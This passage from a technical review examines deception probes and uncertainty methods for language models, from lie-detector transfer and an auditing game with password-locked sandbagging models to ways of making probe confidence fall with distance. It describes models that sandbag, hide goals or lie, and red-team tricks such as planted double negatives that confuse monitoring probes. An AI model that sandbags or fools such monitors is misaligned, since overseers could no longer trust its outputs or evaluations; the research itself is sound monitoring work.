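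Results on other hidden goals varied more. Across eight trained models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. The median was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 from comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie when asked. One model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but 2% when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it serves free customers.

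Linear probes can also transfer well without such a large dataset. Al Zami and colleagues trained their probe only on instruction pairs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had written under unfamiliar prompts. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on lies that prompts had induced in 31 language models. All four tended to do better on more capable models.

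### Lies that models produced themselves

Many probe datasets contain text that researchers wrote and attributed to the model. A probe trained on such text might transfer poorly because the model never chose to lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from Anthropic, tested this explanation with about 200,000 labelled examples from open models. The researchers first asked each model a question neutrally, then applied pressure and looked for contradictions with its earlier answer. The 12 settings included role-play, flattery and pretending to be bad at chess.

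Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but AUROC on new types reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above the result from asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. So training on lies from the models themselves didn't solve the transfer problem, at least for this method. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to fine-tuning and say that methods based on internal representations might do better.

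Whether a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make pictures from text characters worked on models that hid their skill at chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Combining more datasets didn't improve transfer, although it did in *Telling FIBS*. The two studies used different detectors, data and tests, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

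Even lies that a model produces itself may depend on an instruction to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a probe-based detector separately on deception with and without an added instruction. The detector distinguished instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely detected deception without one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, only 122 of 2,928 deceptive test responses came without an added instruction, so an average over all of them would hide the failure. If AUROC were 1 on the instructed responses and 0.5 on the others, the overall AUROC would be 0.98.

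### False alarms in an auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what can raise a deception score. A red team trained five language models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed worse on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing the password. Among other methods, the blue team trained probes on instructions to be honest or dishonest and averaged their scores over each response.

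The red team gave Oak and a harmless model, Baobab, the distracting habits of overusing double negatives and repeating the options of multiple-choice questions. Both habits triggered many spurious probe activations. The auditors could see which text caused them, but had no clean way to correct for it and check whether any evidence of sandbagging remained.

If 20 tokens in a 200-token response score 10 points too high, the average rises by 1 point. Removing those tokens would correct the average, but only if the auditor knows that their scores reflect only a habit of phrasing. That is hard to know, because a sandbagging model could put a double negative and a deliberate error in the same sentence. Subtracting the average score on ordinary chats doesn't correct for repeated options, because most chats contain no options to repeat.

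The probes succeeded on Cedar. They gave it high scores across many evaluations, both on their own and compared with chat or a harmless reference model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared Cedar with and without the password. Scores were significantly higher when it was sandbagging, even after they accounted for whether its answers were correct. This comparison is stronger than one with chat because the model and the evaluation stay the same. Noughts and crosses was the one odd exception, since scores there tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly.

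The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this evidence. It relied mainly on other methods, missed Cedar, and classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It had checked its probes by telling each model to sandbag and seeing whether the scores rose. They didn't rise for Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe. After the same kind of check on Cedar, the team wasn't convinced that the probe had learned the right thing.

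The choice of control set caused a separate false alarm. The blue team had used a small set of harmless conversations that the models hadn't written. Another harmless model, Maple, scored high compared with these and came under suspicion. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used the larger, more varied Alpaca set.

### What subtracting a control score repairs

Natarajan and colleagues use a similar correction to compare 16 deception probes, each trained on instructions for a different kind of deception. They subtract each probe's median score on Alpaca from its other scores, so an adjusted score of zero is typical of ordinary chat for every probe.

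This removes differences in the probes' offsets. If one probe scores every input 5 points higher than another, its median is also 5 points higher, and the difference cancels. The same applies when one model's scores are higher than another's on all text, including chat.

The subtraction doesn't remove differences in slope, so a probe with twice the slope still gives adjusted scores that are twice as large. Al Zami and colleagues therefore divided scores by their standard deviation on Alpaca before adding the scores of two detectors.

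Subtracting the median also doesn't change any of the probe's decisions if the threshold comes from the same chat data. For a score s, a median m and a threshold q, s − m exceeds q − m exactly when s exceeds q. The method would not have caught any of the 139 lies that Al Zami and colleagues' probe missed. Catching them required a control set of honest answers to similar questions, which a developer may not have for a new domain.

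The subtraction also cannot improve a poor ranking within a dataset. With standard instructions, the probe that Natarajan and colleagues used as their baseline had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK both before and after the subtraction, so it tended to score honest answers above lies. In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer about problems with the 737 MAX, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified the answer correctly.

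Choosing the best instructions for that dataset raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten datasets, choosing the best of the 16 probes for each raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but this choice used the test labels. A single probe chosen on validation data averaged 0.721. Probes trained on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. As in Yoo and Skapars' experiment, the activations usually contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe's direction was wrong.

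### Which failures come from distance

Every shifted threshold involves movement along w, but not necessarily extrapolation. To show that extrapolation caused an error, researchers would need to show that the activation lay beyond the training data's range along w, and that the probe was wrong because its score kept rising or falling there.

None of the failures above comes with that evidence. The 139 undetected lies show that two new kinds of text, chat and denials of knowledge, have different positions along w, but both could still be within the range of the training scores. Reversed rankings, such as Kumar's AUROC of 0.147, show that the learned direction doesn't match the new task, which can happen at any distance from the training data.

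Spurious features are a better-supported explanation in some cases. The red team trained its models to use double negatives to raise the scores, and this worked. Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector from role-play in which models falsely denied knowledge. At the Alpaca threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies about knowledge, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It was responding to the denial, whether or not the denial was true. A feature like this can also push an activation far along w, so both explanations can apply to the same error.

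Bad labels can affect both training and testing. In Kumar's instruction dataset, between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" may contain no deception, because the model gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probes detected both these examples and the successful lies with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They had apparently learned to recognise the instruction, which the labels were based on. Hopkins and colleagues revised about 25% of their labels on closer inspection, and Cooney and colleagues report label errors in the part of Liars' Bench that includes denials about hazardous knowledge. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.90.

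Few studies of deception probes report how far their test activations lie from the training activations, along w or in any other direction. A first check would be to count the errors whose scores fall outside the training range. The test and training scores would both have to be for single tokens or both be averages over responses, because many of these probes are trained on individual tokens but score averages over whole responses. Averages usually vary less than single-token scores, so a response can have an ordinary average even if some of its tokens score far outside the training range.

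## How to make confidence fall with distance

Temperature scaling changes a probe's slope and a new threshold changes its cut-off, but the logit still grows linearly. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, as Hein and colleagues point out, because inputs far from the training data get high confidence. For confidence to fall with distance, the calculation must include something missing from w·x + b, such as the distance to the training data or how firmly those data determine the weights.

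### Averaging over plausible weights

Many weight vectors fit a training set almost equally well. They give similar scores near the training activations but can disagree far away, so averaging their probabilities should lower confidence where they disagree.

The Laplace approximation is a cheap way to describe these weight vectors. We train the probe as usual and call the result m. Close to m, the total training loss is shaped like a bowl, and we measure how sharply it curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the weights fits the data much worse, so few values are plausible. Where it is shallow, many are. The approximation treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, where S is the inverse of the curvature matrix. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, that matrix is

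Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + I/σ₀²,

where the sum runs over the training examples, pᵢ is the probe's probability for example i, and I is the identity matrix. The prior variance σ₀² is how widely we assume each weight could vary before seeing any data. A weaker penalty corresponds to a larger σ₀².

For a given activation x, the logit now has a mean of m·x and a variance of xᵀSx. The average probability is approximately the sigmoid of

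z = m·x / √(1 + (π/8)xᵀSx).

If we multiply x by a growing number α, the numerator grows in proportion to α. The variance grows with α², so its square root also grows in proportion to α, and z levels off at m·x / √((π/8)xᵀSx).

In one dimension with a mean weight of 2 and no offset, the probabilities are:

| x | Fixed weight of 2 | Weight variance 0.25 | Weight variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
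| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

The method caps confidence, but the cap can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With a variance of 0.25, the cap is 0.998, which most people would still read as near certainty. This figure is slightly low because the formula for z is an approximation. Very far from the training data, almost every plausible weight gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the exact average is the share of plausible weights that are positive. That share is 0.99997 for a variance of 0.25 and 0.84 for a variance of 4.

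More training data raises the cap on confidence. In the earlier example with class means of ±1, where the correct slope is 2, about 60 training examples give a weight variance of 0.25. With 1,000 examples, the variance is about 0.015 and the formula puts the cap within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. The cap is this high because the averaging accounts for uncertainty about the slope, and 1,000 examples leave little of that. The original problem was uncertainty about whether the log-odds stay linear beyond the data, which the averaging doesn't account for.

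Averaging has more effect in directions that the training activations don't cover. Moving an activation at right angles to every training activation doesn't change an ordinary probe's logit. The first term of the curvature matrix is zero in such a direction, so the weight variance stays at σ₀². Suppose an activation has a mean logit of 6 with a variance of 1, which gives a probability of 0.994. If σ₀² is 0.01, a shift of length 64 in uncovered directions adds 41 to the variance, and the probability falls to 0.81. A shift of length 640 lowers it to 0.54.

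But familiar inputs can also lie partly in directions that the training data doesn't cover. If activations spread equally in all 4,096 dimensions and the training set has 500 examples, about 88% of a new activation's squared length lies outside the space that the examples span. This adds about 36 to the variance of its logit, nearly as much as the shift of 64 added. The effect should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions.

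The denominator of z is always positive, so averaging never changes which label is more likely, and accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. The ranking of inputs by predicted probability can change because the denominator differs between inputs.

### Tests of averaging on images and language models

Kristiadi and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the last layer of image classifiers, a layer that works much like a probe. From each of four datasets, they chose the two classes hardest to tell apart. They measured average confidence on familiar test images and on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100.

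| Dataset | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, averaged | Noise, ordinary | Noise, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 53.5% |

Confidence on the noise fell to nearly 50%, but confidence on familiar images also fell by 19 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy was the same before and after, so the two sets of probabilities for familiar images can't both be well calibrated.

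The prior variance σ₀² controls this trade-off. Raising it lowers confidence everywhere, including near the training data. The researchers point out that they can't choose it using familiar validation data alone, since those data contain nothing far away. They instead looked for a value that fitted familiar images well and gave low confidence on uniform noise, so the result depends partly on the noise they chose.

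Their theorem covers two classes, and the method failed in one case with ten. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the averaged MNIST classifier was still 99.9% confident, although the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence fell to 17.4%. Averaging over the weights of every layer reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but was much slower. Predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds normally, 1.7 seconds with last-layer averaging and about 150 seconds with all-layer averaging. For a linear probe on 4,096-entry activations, S has about 17 million entries, so the extra arithmetic is large compared with computing w·x but small compared with running a language model.

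A later method brings confidence all the way down to 0.5. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features to a trained network, in a form that can be computed exactly. These features make the variance grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square, so z shrinks slowly towards zero. In the one-dimensional example with a weight variance of 0.25, adding 0.01x³ to the variance gives a probability of 0.95 at x = 100 and 0.58 at x = 10,000.

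*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses Bayesian linear models to predict whether a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. These linear models predict how each layer changes the activation, rather than averaging over the weights of a correctness probe. One set is fitted on questions the language model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, the method compares how well the two sets predict the activations, and an ordinary logistic regression combines these comparisons into a probability.

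The table gives AUROC, then ECE, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each AUROC is for a method combined with the language model's own probability for its answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's own probability | 0.809, 0.124 | 0.650, 0.258 | 0.791, 0.093 | 0.743, 0.196 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.811, 0.029 | 0.829, 0.033 | 0.795, 0.035 | 0.769, 0.038 |
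| Bayesian linear models | 0.812, 0.030 | 0.829, 0.031 | 0.795, 0.033 | 0.770, 0.033 |
| Simple Gaussians, not Bayesian | 0.812, 0.025 | 0.829, 0.028 | 0.796, 0.028 | 0.773, 0.030 |

The Bayesian models were barely better than logistic regression on raw activations, and fitting a simple Gaussian to each neuron did at least as well. The final logistic regression was trained and tested on different parts of the same MMLU data, so its good calibration doesn't show what would happen on unfamiliar questions. In another experiment, on open-ended trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues replaced the Bayesian models with a sparse probe on the activations to save computation.

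### Ensembles of linear probes

An ensemble approximates the same average with a limited number of trained probes. A common method is to train each probe on a random resample of the training set and average the probes' probabilities.

Far from the data, each member's probability is close to 0 or 1, so the ensemble's average approaches the fraction of members that predict "positive". If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 4, about 84 of 100 members predict "positive", and the average settles near 0.84. If the variance is 0.25, only about one member in 32,000 predicts "negative", so all 100 members will almost certainly agree, and the ensemble's confidence will approach 1 just as a single probe's does.

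Ensembles also lack one advantage of the Laplace approximation, which lowers confidence when an input moves at right angles to all the training activations. If the ensemble's members are L2-penalised logistic regressions, such a move changes no member's logit, so it doesn't increase their disagreement.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) found in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* that ensembles can be overconfident even without a distribution shift. They trained ensembles of 100 linear probes on images, with labels randomised so that the right probability for some images was 0.5. With eight or more training examples, the ensembles gave those images probabilities near 0 or 1. The probes in each ensemble also disagreed less with two examples than with more, although less evidence should have made the ensemble less certain. This is probably because resamples of two examples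 are too similar to produce different probes.

### Radial basis functions and Gaussian processes

A radial basis function network makes its scores depend on distance directly. Its score for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples x_l. Each example adds a bump centred on itself, with height α_kl and a width set by γ. Far from every example, all the bumps are practically zero. The classes then have equal scores, and each of K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

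Hein and colleagues prove how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the bump heights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 20, both probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.5 once r reaches 2.6. Making the bumps 100 times taller increases the required r only to 3.4, because a bump falls so steeply.

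The width of the bumps is hard to choose in high dimensions. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, two familiar activations are typically about 90 units apart. The bumps must be wide enough to cover that gap, or the probe will give 0.5 to every new input. With γ = 1/8,192, a bump falls to 37% of its height at 90 units, and the theorem's guarantee for A = 20 begins only at 238 units. A shift of length 64 into directions that the training data don't cover would shrink every score by 39%. This would reduce a logit of 6 to 3.6, which lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.97.

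A Gaussian process probe replaces a single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. Its kernel sets how strongly the label of one activation should influence the prediction for another. For each input, the probe gives a distribution over possible probabilities, which distinguishes two cases where the average is 0.5. The distribution is concentrated around 0.5 when the labels near the input are evenly mixed, and wide when the probe has no relevant examples.

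Wang and colleagues use a kernel based on the cosine of the angle between two activations, after adding a constant entry of 1 to each. This makes the probe sensitive mainly to an activation's direction. With a training activation of (3, 0), the cosine is 0.96 for a new activation at (30, 0), even though it is ten times as far from the origin, and only 0.01 for one at (0, 30). As activations move farther out in the training activation's direction, the probe's confidence levels off because the kernel is bounded, but it doesn't fall. A kernel based on distance, such as the bump above, would make confidence fall.

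In tests on images, the Gaussian process probe ranked positive and negative examples about as well as an ordinary linear probe, sometimes with as few as ten training examples. It also detected uniform noise as unfamiliar about as well as the best alternative on each task. The researchers didn't test it on language models, and noise is much easier to detect than unfamiliar but well-formed text.

### An extra class that wins far from the data

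Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary linear scores and add a class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

v·x² + c.

Here x² is x with each entry squared, and every entry of v is positive. In their networks, x is the last hidden layer's output. This logit grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually exceeds any linear logit.

Suppose the positive class has a logit of x, the negative class −x, and the extra class 0.5x² − 6:

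| x | Positive | Negative | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.00001 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | practically 1 |

The squared term also has a probabilistic justification. In the earlier example of a ratio of two tiny numbers, we added a broad third Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. Its logit relative to the two narrow classes is 0.495x² plus a constant, so adding the extra class gives the same result as Bayes' rule would if some inputs came from a much broader distribution.

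Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images and compared it with an ordinary "none of these" class, which has a linear logit and also trains on outliers. They also tested a density check that fits Gaussians to the network's features. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar, at a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. Each range covers five training datasets.

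| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction | Realistic unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99–100% | 99.7–100% | 11–77% |
| "None" class, linear logit | 0–80% | 20–100% | 2–28% |
| Extra class, squared logit | 0% | 0% | 1–26% |
| Gaussian density check | 0% | 0% | 8–66% |

The squared logit solved the problem far from the training data, where the linear "none" class was unreliable. Both methods did about equally well on realistic images, so the improvement there probably came from training on outliers. The Gaussian check needs no outliers and was perfect at 10,000 units, but it was much weaker on realistic images.

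Rashid and colleagues suggest applying their method to language models as future work. To use it for a probe, a developer would need a large collection of unfamiliar texts that resemble those the probe will be used on, and it isn't obvious how to get such a collection.

### A third class for statements that are neither true nor false

When we can name a kind of unfamiliar input in advance, we can give the probe a separate class for it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* does this with a method called sAwMIL. It trains three linear probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, to separate that class from the other two. A softmax then turns their rescaled scores into three probabilities. The "neither" examples are statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

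The method also uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of labels. In a simple version, we take 99 labelled statements that the probe didn't train on and compute 1 minus the probability it gave to each correct label. Suppose the 90th smallest of these values is 0.4. For a new statement, the set then includes every label to which the probe gives a probability of at least 0.6. If the new statement comes from the same source as the 99, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

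A statement with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set with one label. One with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets an empty set, which means it is too unusual to classify. If the 90th value had been 0.75, the second statement would have got a set with two labels.

Conformal prediction didn't make two-class truth probes work on these data. The researchers added it to three such probes and counted a statement as "neither" unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. The probes still often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false. An ordinary three-class probe without conformal prediction did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token, so the "neither" training examples seem to have mattered most. sAwMIL did better when the probes used every token and when they were tested on a new subject.

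However, a third linear class responds to a kind of input, not to distance. The probability of one of the three labels still approaches 1 as an input moves farther along almost any straight path. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover such inputs, because it holds only for inputs like the labelled ones used to set the cut-off. The class may also cover less than its name suggests, since a probe could recognise invented names without recognising real facts that the language model never learned. The researchers note that their synthetic examples need further validation.

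The next table compares the limiting behaviour of these methods for two kinds of displacement. We assume that the ensemble and the third class use penalised linear probes.

| Method | Far along the probe direction | Far in a direction absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Certain | Unchanged |
| Laplace approximation | Levels off, possibly near 1 | Falls to 0.5 |
| Ensemble | Certain if the members agree | Unchanged |
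| Radial basis functions | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 |
| Gaussian process, cosine kernel | Levels off | Falls to about 0.5 |
| Extra class, squared logit | "Unfamiliar" wins | "Unfamiliar" wins |
| Third class, linear logit | Certain of one label | Unchanged |

### Checking familiarity separately

Instead of changing the probe, a developer can leave it alone and withhold its score when an activation looks unfamiliar. The usual check fits a Gaussian to the training activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the Mahalanobis distance

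D = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the training mean, in units of the training data's spread in each direction. Suppose the training activations are two-dimensional and centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and the probe's logit is the activation's first entry. If the activations are Gaussian, a share e^(−D²/2) of them lies beyond distance D, so a cut-off of 3.03 would withhold the probe's answer on 1% of familiar inputs.

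| Activation | Probability | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0.998 | 6 | 2 | Score reported |
| (4, 3) | 0.98 | 5 | 6.1 | Score withheld |
| (15, 0) | 0.9999997 | 15 | 5 | Score withheld |

The activation at (4, 3) is closer to the centre than the one at (6, 0), but the training data almost never reach 3 on the second axis. The probe gives that axis no weight, so its score alone doesn't show that the activation is unusual.

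In 4,096 dimensions, the check becomes very sensitive to changes that barely affect the probe. In the earlier example, where activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, they lie at a distance of about 64, give or take 0.7. A shift of 20 units in a random direction moves a typical activation to a distance of 67, which only about one in 100,000 training activations exceeds. But the shift changes the logit of a probe with a slope of 2 by only about 0.6. A new language or document format could easily cause such a shift, and the check would then withhold many scores that were still correct.

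The same check can miss the changes that matter most. A shift of 5 units along the probe direction changes the logit by 10, enough to turn an undecided probe into a nearly certain one. But it increases a typical activation's distance only from 64 to 64.2, well within the normal range. The other 4,095 directions contribute so much to the total that an extreme value along the probe direction barely changes it. A developer can fix this by also checking whether the logit lies within its range on the training data, which requires no covariance matrix.

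Neither check detects errors on activations that resemble the training data. If the share of true statements changes, or a new topic needs a different probe direction, the probe can be confidently wrong at distances typical of training examples.

Estimating Σ is also hard. In 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 500 examples, the estimate has no inverse because it shows no variation in at least 3,597 directions. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why a Mahalanobis check did worse than their method when there were few training examples.

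If a developer adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ, as before, its size determines how much the missing directions count. With a constant of 0.01, a displacement of one unit in such a direction counts as ten standard deviations, and with a constant of 1 it counts as one. The training activations have no displacement in these directions, but activations from new familiar inputs usually have some. A cut-off based on the training activations would therefore reject far too many familiar inputs, so the developer should set it using held-out data. The developer can also measure distance only along the 100 or so directions in which the training data vary most. This makes the estimate stable, but changes outside those directions again have no effect on the distance.

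### Distance as evidence and as a reason to fall back

Mahalanobis distance can also serve as an input to a probe. Stacey and colleagues include two such methods in ProbeDrift, their test of probes under increasing shifts. Both compute an activation's distance from a set of training examples at each layer and train a probe to predict from these distances whether the language model's answer is right. SATMD uses the distances as they are, while SATRMD uses relative distances, which also depend on how far the activation is from a separate reference set.

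The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one.

| Method | Same dataset | Mixture | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer probe on activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
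| Model's token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The distance-based probes did worse than the multilayer probe under every shift on this model. On Gemma-2-9B, the relative version did better than the multilayer probe in two of the four shifted settings. But measuring distance didn't make these probes robust. They learn how distance relates to errors on one dataset, and that relation may not hold on another.

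Hybrid Back-Off, Stacey and colleagues' own method, gives the probe less weight as an activation gets farther from the training data. It ranks the new activation's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training activations and expresses the rank as a number R between 0 and 1. The model's token probabilities get a weight of R + 0.5, capped at 1, and the multilayer probe gets the rest. For example, an activation with a smaller distance than 80% of the training activations has an R of about 0.2, so the probe gets a weight of about 0.3. From the median training distance onwards, the probe gets no weight.

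On familiar data, the combination, Hybrid Back-Off, did slightly better than either the probe or token probabilities alone. In the three settings with the largest shifts, it scored exactly the same as token probabilities alone, which suggests that the probe had almost no influence there. This avoided the probe's failures, but it works only if the fallback is good, and for long answers it wasn't. On Llama's long answers, token probabilities had a ratio of −0.01, and Hybrid Back-Off reduced the ratio on familiar data from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20. On Gemma's long answers, the ratio fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

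Hybrid Back-Off also doesn't produce a probability that an answer is right. It combines the ranks of the two scores within a test set, so it needs the whole set before it can score a single answer. A monitor that judges each input as it arrives would need a fixed collection of earlier scores to rank against, and its output would still be a rank.
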